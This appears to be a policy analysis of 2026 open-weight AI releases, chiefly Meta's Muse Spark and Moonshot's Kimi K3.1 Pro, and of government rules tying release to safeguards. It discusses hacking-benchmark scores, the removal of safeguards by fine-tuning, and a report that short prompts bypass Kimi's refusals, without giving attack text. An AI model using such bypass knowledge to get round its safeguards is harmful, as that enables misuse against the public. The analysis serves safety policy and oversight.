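Competition with Chinese developers could also explain Meta's change of course, even without any improvement in safeguards. When Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay on the company's approach to AI. Fortune (2026) reported his argument that American developers face disadvantages against Chinese rivals. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) presented the October release as a way to strengthen Meta's position in a field where Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai had made progress.

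According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang expects open-source AI to dominate and wants its centre of gravity to remain in the United States. He also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and thinks that is good. For him, spreading the model's abilities is a large part of the reason to release its weights.

Meta also had commercial reasons to return to open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed the move to the rising costs of running AI and to businesses that wanted control over their models. Fortune suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta may still earn money from the model, since Financial Express reports that companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate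 agreement before they can sell access to it through an API.

Another explanation is that Muse Spark was no longer Meta's most advanced model, as it had been in April. Wang said that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology. By October that was Muse Wonder, so Meta could publish Muse Spark without giving away its best work. On this account, Muse Wonder would also become easier to release once Meta had a better model, whether or not anyone had found a way to make its safeguards last.

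The order of events suggests that Meta already wanted to publish the weights before it had safeguards to cite. It said in April that it hoped to do so, promised in August to release the weights of version 1.2, and reported in October that the model had met its thresholds. The extra training may still have been a condition of the release, and some of the nine weeks after the August promise may have gone into it. But Meta also worked on other preparations in that time, including making the model run well on Apple computers and several makes of chip. Meta doesn't say in the announcement that it would have kept the weights private without the extra training, or explain why a model family it kept closed in April was acceptable to publish in October.

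## Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking data removed before release

In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, disclosed more about its data filtering than Meta had. It had removed data about hacking from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained another version with the data left in, and compared the two on the same test. It then published the weights of the filtered version.

### Kimi K3 and the government tests

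Moonshot had released another strong open-weight model, Kimi K3, only three months earlier. It launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest open-weight models ever, and described alarm in Washington and Silicon Valley at how quickly China was catching up.

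The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability before its weights were released. Forkast (2026) dates their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), to 23 July. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for the rival open model GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average.

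The agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack a system when asked, though it was much worse at this than the best closed models. The agencies ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, so their estimate of its overall ability is less certain than their estimates for other models.

The result matched a wider pattern of open models becoming more capable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an earlier UK AISI estimate that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. UK AISI warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable over long hacking sessions than the open models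 Irregular had previously tested.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned. It had a commercial reason to do so. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that a company that gives away its weights can still sell subscriptions and API access. The release made K3 available to everyone without an effective safeguard against hacking, and its modest ability was the main limit on the harm it could do.

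### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and made it available through its apps and API. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" and says this later training used much more computing. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on one test of programming agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%.

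Developers usually train such models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a large amount of general text. In mid-training, it learns from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection that often includes a lot of code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developer rewards success.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased the later training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That may be too generous, because someone included those security tasks, even if only as part of a broad mix.

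Moonshot then removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It did not redo K3's pretraining, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had, and the removal could only limit what the later training added. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tested filtering from the start of training.

### The test and its result

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. According to Maier, the test gives an AI agent a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint. The agent has three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing, with the program's usual protections switched on. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use.

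The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and the version trained with the hacking data left in solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had solved 33.3%.

The size of the effect depends on how one describes it. The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, which is about a tenth fewer successes. It also doubled the number of failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. For a decision about release, the comparison with K3 is more useful, because people could already download K3. Further training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points with the security data, and raised it by 47.7 points without. The removal therefore prevented about a sixth of the increase:

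$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} \approx 0.17$$

The test also appears to be very small. Besides these three scores, Moonshot reported 57.1% for GLM-5.3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two other Chinese open models. The smallest test that could produce all five percentages has 21 tasks, with the models solving 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19. A test of 42 tasks would also fit, but only if every model happened to solve an even number.

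If there were 21 tasks, the two versions' scores differed by two tasks. If the removal had no effect and the versions differed on only two tasks by luck, the released model would do worse on both a quarter of the time. The result is in the expected direction, but a test this small can't show with any confidence that the removal worked, let alone how well. Moonshot could largely settle the matter by publishing the number of tasks and repeating the comparison several times.

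The limit of three attempts matters too, because someone who has downloaded the model can try as often as they like. If the released model had the same chance of success on every attempt at every task, that chance would be about 42%, from the formula for repeated requests in the discussion of Muse Spark. It would then solve about 89% of the tasks within four attempts and 94% within five, so one or two more attempts would make up for removing the hacking data. Tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may never solve some of them, so extra attempts would probably help less than this.

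Even so, few developers have published a comparison like Moonshot's, which was between two versions of the same model. OpenAI assessed the effect of its filter by comparing gpt-oss with a different product. Maier suggests that other developers of both open and closed models could be asked to report the same kind of comparison as Moonshot.

### Why most of the ability remained

Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skills. Exploiting a flaw means reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does with unexpected input, writing a program and fixing it when it fails. Moonshot kept the data that teaches these skills because its customers want a model that can program. *Closing in on Mythos 5*, a newsletter by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Moonshot's team concluded that better general programming data had also made the model better at hacking.

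In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI similarly warns that a model trained on another model's harmless programming answers may learn skills that also apply to attacks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in discouraging people from copying its models, but its point about skills doesn't depend on that. The warning may be relevant to Moonshot, because the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If the accusation is true, some hacking skill could have come from examples that no filter for security material would catch.

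Virology is easier than hacking to separate from a model's other abilities. The developer of the hypothetical Heron could remove virology papers and the model would still program well. Removing hacking as thoroughly would probably also remove much of Heron's programming ability, which was one of the main reasons to publish the model. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies, and Moonshot's result suggests that it also works poorly for skills with many ordinary uses.

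Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it as long as general programming ability keeps improving. His conclusion fits the figures, though they come from one model and a small test. A developer who also filtered the pretraining data might limit hacking ability more.

### What the headlines said

Moonshot claimed only that removing the data had made the model worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, and acknowledged that the model was still better at hacking than K3. Several headlines left out what the model was being compared with. The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* and The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* could both give the impression that the new model was less dangerous than K3, although its score on Moonshot's own test was more than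 twice as high.

The articles vary in how much they correct this. The Indian Express reports that the model outperformed its predecessor and that nobody had independently verified the results. The News International doesn't mention K3's score, and says the approach tackles the risk "at the foundational training level", although Moonshot removed data only from the later stages. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot had removed the cybersecurity data from the model's training, without saying that the removal didn't cover pretraining.

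Moonshot's figures show that it released a very capable programming model that still had most of its hacking ability. Officials or other developers who read only the headlines could conclude that Moonshot had found a way to release such a model without that ability.

### Moonshot's release rule

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also says K3.1 Pro still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months.

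Maier objects that outsiders can't check this because the comparison with closed models rests on an internal test. But Moonshot's table of results, in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives no scores for closed models on xdev-bench-hard. The table compares K3.1 Pro with closed models on ExploitBench, which the government agencies had used for K3, and on ExploitGym. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes the latter as a large benchmark of agents' ability to develop attacks, from a collaboration led by the University of California, Berkeley.

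| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | xdev-bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 100 | 42.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | – | – | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | – | – | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
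| Kimi K3 (open) | 32 | – | 33.3 |

The ExploitBench score for K3 comes from UK AISI and CAISI, and the rest come from Moonshot, so the rise from 32 to 74.7 may partly reflect different test conditions.

K3.1 Pro is behind all three closed models on both outside benchmarks, which supports the claim about the absolute frontier. The claim about three months needs other evidence, because those three models came out in September. Colville reports that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, beat K3.1 Pro by only three percentage points on a key benchmark.

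If removing the hacking data lowered K3.1 Pro's score on that benchmark by more than three points, the unfiltered version would have scored higher than Mythos 5. But the table gives no score for the unfiltered version on either outside benchmark. The unfiltered version might still have satisfied the main rule, because no model could exceed GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

Moonshot's rule is much looser than the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss. In the earlier notation, OpenAI required the most capable altered version to stay below a fixed threshold H. Moonshot's rule is roughly

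$$C(\theta) \le F(t)$$

where C(θ) is the hacking ability of the weights as released and F(t) is the ability of the best closed model at the time.

Moonshot's rule doesn't account for what an attacker could do to the weights. Moonshot reported no fine-tuning results, so its account leaves unknown how easily someone could restore the lost ability. The version trained with security data doesn't set an upper limit on the hacking ability an attacker could reach, because an attacker could train the model much more deliberately. OpenAI found that such training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but K3.1 Pro is far better at programming and may respond differently.

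Computing costs alone wouldn't deter many attackers. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so by the same rough scaling used for Muse Spark Open, the 10,000-step attack from the filtering study would cost about $3,000, plus suitable hardware and data.

The other difference is that F(t) keeps rising. Whenever a closed developer releases a model better at hacking, Moonshot's rule makes it acceptable to publish the weights of a model that is just as good. OpenAI had already placed Astra at its Critical level for hacking. Even if Moonshot treated the three months as a firm condition for later releases, from December 2026 it could publish a model as good at hacking as Astra.

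The rule also treats a closed model's full ability as if everyone could use it. When UK AISI and CAISI compared K3 with closed American models, they switched off those models' system-level safeguards, which remain on for the public. People without special access get less help from a closed model than its score suggests, so the best open model is often the more relevant comparison for them. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was slightly ahead of K3.1 Pro, probably by a single task, so on this test K3.1 Pro added little to what people could already download.

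A delay still has some value. If closed models can find a flaw three months before open ones can, people with access to the closed models have time to repair it. But the repair protects only systems whose owners install it. Hacktron's *php2shell* points out that some systems remain vulnerable for months or years after a repair is available because of outdated components, the cost of taking systems offline and a lack of resources.

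### Do open weights help defenders?

Moonshot also defended the release by arguing that open weights would let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. It said this ability should spread gradually rather than be concentrated in a few closed systems.

The argument has some support. Defenders and attackers need many of the same skills, and closed models can refuse to help either. Hugging Face found this when guardrails hindered its investigation into a hack. Some organisations also can't send their code to another company. A bank, for example, could run K3.1 Pro on its own machines to look for flaws in twenty-year-old software that no security firm has examined.

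But many defenders don't need the weights. K3.1 Pro was already available through Moonshot's API, where it costs less than K3 did. Closed developers can also give selected people fuller access. Hacktron describes how a researcher in OpenAI's Daybreak programme used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, which runs a large share of websites, and worked with PHP's maintainers to fix them. Such programmes favour people the company is willing to approve, so they may miss a small organisation with old software and no security staff.

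Such an organisation would also struggle to run K3.1 Pro itself. IT之家 estimates that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is far more than an ordinary computer can handle. The organisation could pay another company to host the model, as an attacker could, but the first organisations able to use the weights directly will be well funded.

Moonshot's two arguments also conflict. If spreading hacking ability helps defenders more than attackers, removing the security data made the model less useful to the people Moonshot wanted to help. If it helps attackers more, releasing a model that still solves 81% of the tasks is hard to justify on these grounds. Gradual release partly resolves the conflict, since defenders may benefit from an ability once they have had time to prepare for it. It is hard to judge from a test of exploiting flaws alone whether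 the later version gave them enough time. Scores for finding and repairing flaws would be better evidence of how useful the model is for defence.

### The weights and the outside tests

Moonshot met its deadline. Metro Libre reported that the weights were available from Wednesday 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) and other Chinese reports followed on 5 November. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and the company's own licence, which lets people modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology in the week before the announcement, but these were still in draft.

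Outside evidence supports the claim that K3.1 Pro is generally more capable than K3. IT之家 reports that it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which estimates models' performance from the work they do for real users. The ranking drew on more than 17,500 long sessions. K3.1 Pro was also much more reliable than K3 at running commands on a computer, a skill that helps with both ordinary programming and hacking.

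Outside evidence on K3.1 Pro's hacking ability is mixed. According to Colville, Artificial Analysis, whose index had rated Muse Spark, gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity tests. This suggests that removing the data did not make the model worse at hacking than its open-weight rivals.

Hacktron, a security company, tested whether five models could adapt an existing attack on PHP to a new target in an isolated environment. Two closed models succeeded, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in a little over six. K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not complete the first step. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available when K3 launched in July, so this result supports Moonshot's claim to be behind older closed models. It also shows that a high score on xdev-bench-hard may reveal little about performance on a longer, less familiar task.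 But it is one case, and the same model might do better with different tools or more attempts.

Artificial Analysis also found that K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of its questions on safety grounds. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a November post for the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that people could easily bypass the refusals the model does have. As with K3, the main limit on misuse is therefore how well the model can hack, and K3.1 Pro hacks considerably better than K3.

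## Government rules that make release depend on safeguards

OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot each judged their releases by their own rules, but a government could set rules that bind every developer in its territory. A tamper-resistance claim would matter under such rules only if they restricted publication and exempted developers who showed that their safeguards would withstand tampering. Of the rules in force in early December 2026, the European Union's come closest to this.

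| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would judge a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| US report on open weights (2024) | Advice, never a rule | No one |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Dead after a veto | The developer, then auditors and courts |
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer, then the European Commission |
| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice | In use, but voluntary | The developer, outside evaluators and the Commission |
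| China's export-control list | Draft, with a registration duty already in force | The exporter, then the Ministry of Commerce |
| US federal review of advanced models | Voluntary, with terms still secret in September | Federal agencies |
| American AI Security Act | Bill before Congress | The National Security Agency |
| Tiered release in *Beyond the Binary* | Proposal by researchers | Safety institutes and standards bodies |

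### Two American attempts in 2024

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined a class of dangerous "dual-use" models. The class included any model that was very good at something that seriously threatened security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to become so. Models with safeguards against misuse still counted, so refusal training would have made no difference. But the developer of a model trained on filtered data could have argued that nobody could easily restore the missing ability.

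The order also told the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the results in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence on their "marginal risk", meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology, and to be ready to act. Because NTIA recommended no limit on publication, developers had nothing to gain from showing that their safeguards would last. *Beyond the Binary* notes that President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

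California's legislature went much further in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations) and more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards against such harm.

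Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model, with its own duties. The original developer would have remained responsible for cheaper modifications. A company that wanted to publish weights would therefore have needed evidence about attackers with millions of dollars to spend, and whether it was allowed to publish could have depended on a credible claim of tamper resistance.

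The developer would have made that judgement first, with yearly outside audits from 2026. If a safeguard later failed and serious harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued, and a court would have considered whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer that relied on the TAR paper in August 2024 might have had a defence, but relying on it after December, when Qi and colleagues showed how easily the method broke, would have looked careless. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not other copies.

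Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill's thresholds would have excluded gpt-oss-120b, which cost roughly $12 million in computing to train, and probably every Chinese model as well. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026, a fifth of the bill's minimum.

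California's current law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets no comparable condition for release. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that made an honest mistake in claiming tamper resistance would probably face no penalty for the claim.

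### The European Union's condition

The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Chinese models exceed that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks they find. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, early notice of planned open releases is particularly valuable because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

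A code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or in some other way. In the code's safety chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, signatories commit to release a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. Their safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. They must also leave a safety margin in case people get around the safeguards.

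Suppose Heron's developer wants to publish the model under these terms. It could leave the virology knowledge in and claim that the safeguards will hold, or remove that knowledge and claim that attackers can't restore it. Either way, the release would depend on a tamper-resistance claim. If the developer only sold access through an API, it would need only a much weaker claim, because nobody could fine-tune the model without the developer's cooperation.

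Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and report their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office should therefore see the kind of thresholds that OpenAI withheld from METR, though the public may not. The code also generally requires signatories to use independent evaluators.

According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor misuse after an open release. It encourages them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. This is sensible, but it means the initial claim about safeguards matters most for open models, because their developers can do the least if it turns out to be wrong.

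From August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would end official downloads and might persuade European companies to stop using the model, but it wouldn't delete the copies people already had. Meta, one of the largest Western publishers of open weights, declined to sign the code in July 2025 and chose to show compliance in its own way.

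### China's draft export controls

China's draft export controls would restrict the publication of very capable models, but safeguards play little part in them. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), developers would need a licence to export the weights of models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the global top ten for certain abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is large enough to be covered. Larger models may also be covered in future, since The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

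Better safeguards wouldn't take a model out of these categories and could even put it in one. ChinaTalk reports that safety performance is one of the rankings that count towards the top ten, so a moderately capable model could need a licence because it was unusually safe. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property, which would explain why the draft gives so little weight to resistance to misuse.

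The draft would also favour open release over other kinds of export. The controls would not cover technology already public, and new open-source releases could qualify for an automatic licence. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's explanation that developers could usually export as soon as they had reported. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* gives the same account and adds the ministry's concern that hostile groups could use AI to attack critical systems.

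How this would work is unclear. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, points out that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor releases but could later use the licences to delay or block them. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* had already raised the possibility that Beijing would limit open releases to protect its strategic interests. Akin notes that the ministries haven't published all the details of the easier procedures, so they could still make safeguards a condition.

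In one narrow case, a safeguard against leaking training data could help a developer avoid needing a Chinese export licence. The licence would be required to export a model trained on "important data", a legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by a Chinese law firm, describes an exclusion for models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total. To qualify, the data must not have substantially improved the model's usefulness for core research in the field, the developer must have taken the necessary safety measures, and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers. If somebody later fine-tuned the published model until it revealed the data, the ministry could not undo the export.

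The parts of the draft about hacking could give developers a stronger reason to limit a model's abilities. China would ban the export of AI that writes and disguises malicious code above certain thresholds, and require a licence for advanced AI tools that find software flaws. If officials applied these thresholds to general-purpose models, a developer could remove hacking data to stay below them, much as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro. Akin and Colville describe thresholds for what the technology can do, not for what it could do after fine-tuning. A model might therefore be below the thresholds when exported and exceed them after someone abroad fine-tunes it.

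The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the list as a proposal on 3 December. For now, exporters only have to register, and they decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. In these cases the rule seems to have required paperwork but no test of safeguards. ChinaTalk adds that developers have a reason to publish large models before the list becomes final, because the controls won't cover anything already public.

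### The dispute over the American review

In the summer of 2026 the US government decided to review closed AI models but not open-weight ones. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. On 4 August officials told AI companies that the programme would exempt open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* suggested that the aim was to help the US compete with China.

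Under that exemption, claims about safeguards could not change what a developer was allowed to publish. A developer could avoid the review by publishing the weights. But the exemption may not have lasted. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 13 August that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models after all. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the government had finalised its framework but not published it, so outsiders could not read the text to check its scope.

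In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that Meta's plan to publish a later version of Muse Spark was no reason to test it less rigorously than the closed version. He calls the government's review "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse to cooperate could face export controls or other measures.

Reviewing an open model can be useful even if its safeguards can be removed in minutes, because reviewers can first fine-tune the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to learn how dangerous it could become. Some people object that review is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards that the reviewers approved, but this assumes that reviewers would test only the version the developer plans to release. MacCarthy replies to the objection that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning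 or by training another model on their answers, and that this is no reason to do without safeguards. His comparison understates the difference between open and closed models, because a company that offers fine-tuning for a closed model can inspect the data and stop the service.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail the review. Hugging Face and American cloud companies would have to stop offering these models, so most ordinary users couldn't get them. He accepts that American law can't easily reach companies and computers abroad, and suggests cooperating with China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls work only "at the right chokepoints". If a safeguard failed after release, such a ban would be the closest available option to a recall.

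A bill in Congress would make review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The NSA would look for abilities that could aid serious cyberattacks or the use of chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model. If the final rules covered open weights, a developer might win approval by persuading the agency that a safeguard would last.

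The NSA would have 30 days to complete a review, or 60 with an extension. If it missed the deadline, the developer could proceed with the release, and that is riskier for open weights than for a hosted model. Even 60 days is a short time to judge tamper resistance. Outside researchers took about four months to publish the re-evaluation of TAR, and they were studying a small model with public code.

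The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, when Democrats will take control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes strong public demand for AI policy but no agreement yet on its form. Software companies are already lobbying against limits. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance pointed to lower costs and other benefits across many industries.

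Any such rule would need a capable and independent judge, and the government's main civilian testing centre is in poor shape. The centre, which now has a new name, tested Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. A single test attack with the million-dollar computing budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss could use a tenth of the centre's annual budget.

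### Openness in return for demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary* makes the clearest case for tying release to safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, finished it in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. They propose that developers publish a model only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Most models could stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, the developer could share its weights only with approved researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could use the model in a controlled environment without getting the weights.

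AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests. Developers could submit a "safety case", a structured argument that connects precise claims about a model to evidence. Besides TAR and unlearning, Özcan and her co-authors name Deep-Lock, another early-stage method, which encrypts a model's parameters so that only people with a key can modify it.

Part of their case is about incentives. They warn that developers may not use such protections without greater rewards or clearer norms for release. A simple model of Heron's developer shows why the form of the rule matters. Suppose the developer would gain G by publishing the weights instead of only selling access, and that a durable safeguard would cost s. The chance that the rule allows publication is q₀ without the safeguard and q₁ with it. If the developer cares only about this gain, it will build the safeguard when

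$$(q_1 - q_0)\,G > s$$

Under a complete ban, q₀ and q₁ are both 0, and if anyone may publish anything, both are 1. The left side is zero in either case, so the developer has no reason to pay for the safeguard. A conditional rule rewards the work by making q₁ larger than q₀. This is a good argument against a ban that no safeguard could lift, and equally against exempting open models from review. Real developers may also worry about lawsuits, their reputation or the harm itself, so their incentive wouldn't be exactly zero under either policy.

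However, q₁ depends on what the regulator believes. A safeguard that merely passes the tests would benefit the developer as much as one that works, and might cost less. The incentive therefore helps only if the tests are hard to pass with a weak safeguard. TAR and RepNoise both did well in their inventors' tests but later failed in tests run by other people.

### Permanent release and provisional evidence

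A regulator can later reverse a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken open release, and evidence about tamper resistance changes quickly, as the shrinking claim for TAR showed. *Beyond the Binary* itself listed TAR as promising seven months after Qi and colleagues had broken it, so even well-informed policy researchers may not account for the latest results. In their shorter article, Özcan and colleagues acknowledge criticism of these methods but think it "far too early to dismiss their efficacy". If so, it is probably also too early to rely on them for an irreversible decision.

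Suppose the regulator could approve Heron today or wait a year while outside researchers test the safeguard. Let p be the probability that the developer's claim is true and d the probability that a year of testing would expose a false one. L is the harm from publishing Heron if the claim is false, and b is the benefit of publishing it a year sooner. Waiting is better if

$$(1 - p)\,d\,L > b$$

If the regulator is 80% confident in the claim and testing would expose half of all false claims, waiting is better when L is more than ten times b. L could easily be that large for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but probably not for one that could only help with minor fraud.

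This is a reason to delay some releases and demand better evidence, but not to reject conditional rules altogether. Özcan and her co-authors accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness, even though this would leave most of the world without access to them. For other models, the tiers could allow time for testing. Heron's developer could sell access through an API, give approved researchers the weights to attack for a year, and publish the weights only if the safeguard held.

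Weights shared only with approved people can still leak. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to selected researchers, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. A year of successful tests is also weak evidence that safeguards will withstand attackers with better tools three years later. The regulator could require a safety margin to account for this, as the EU code does, but it would have little evidence for how large the margin should be.

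## How a release rule can cancel the benefit of a safeguard

A rule that lets developers release more capable models in return for better safeguards can cancel the safety benefit of those safeguards. The simple model below uses invented numbers and is not a published result. It shows when the benefit disappears and when it remains.

### Publishing up to the limit

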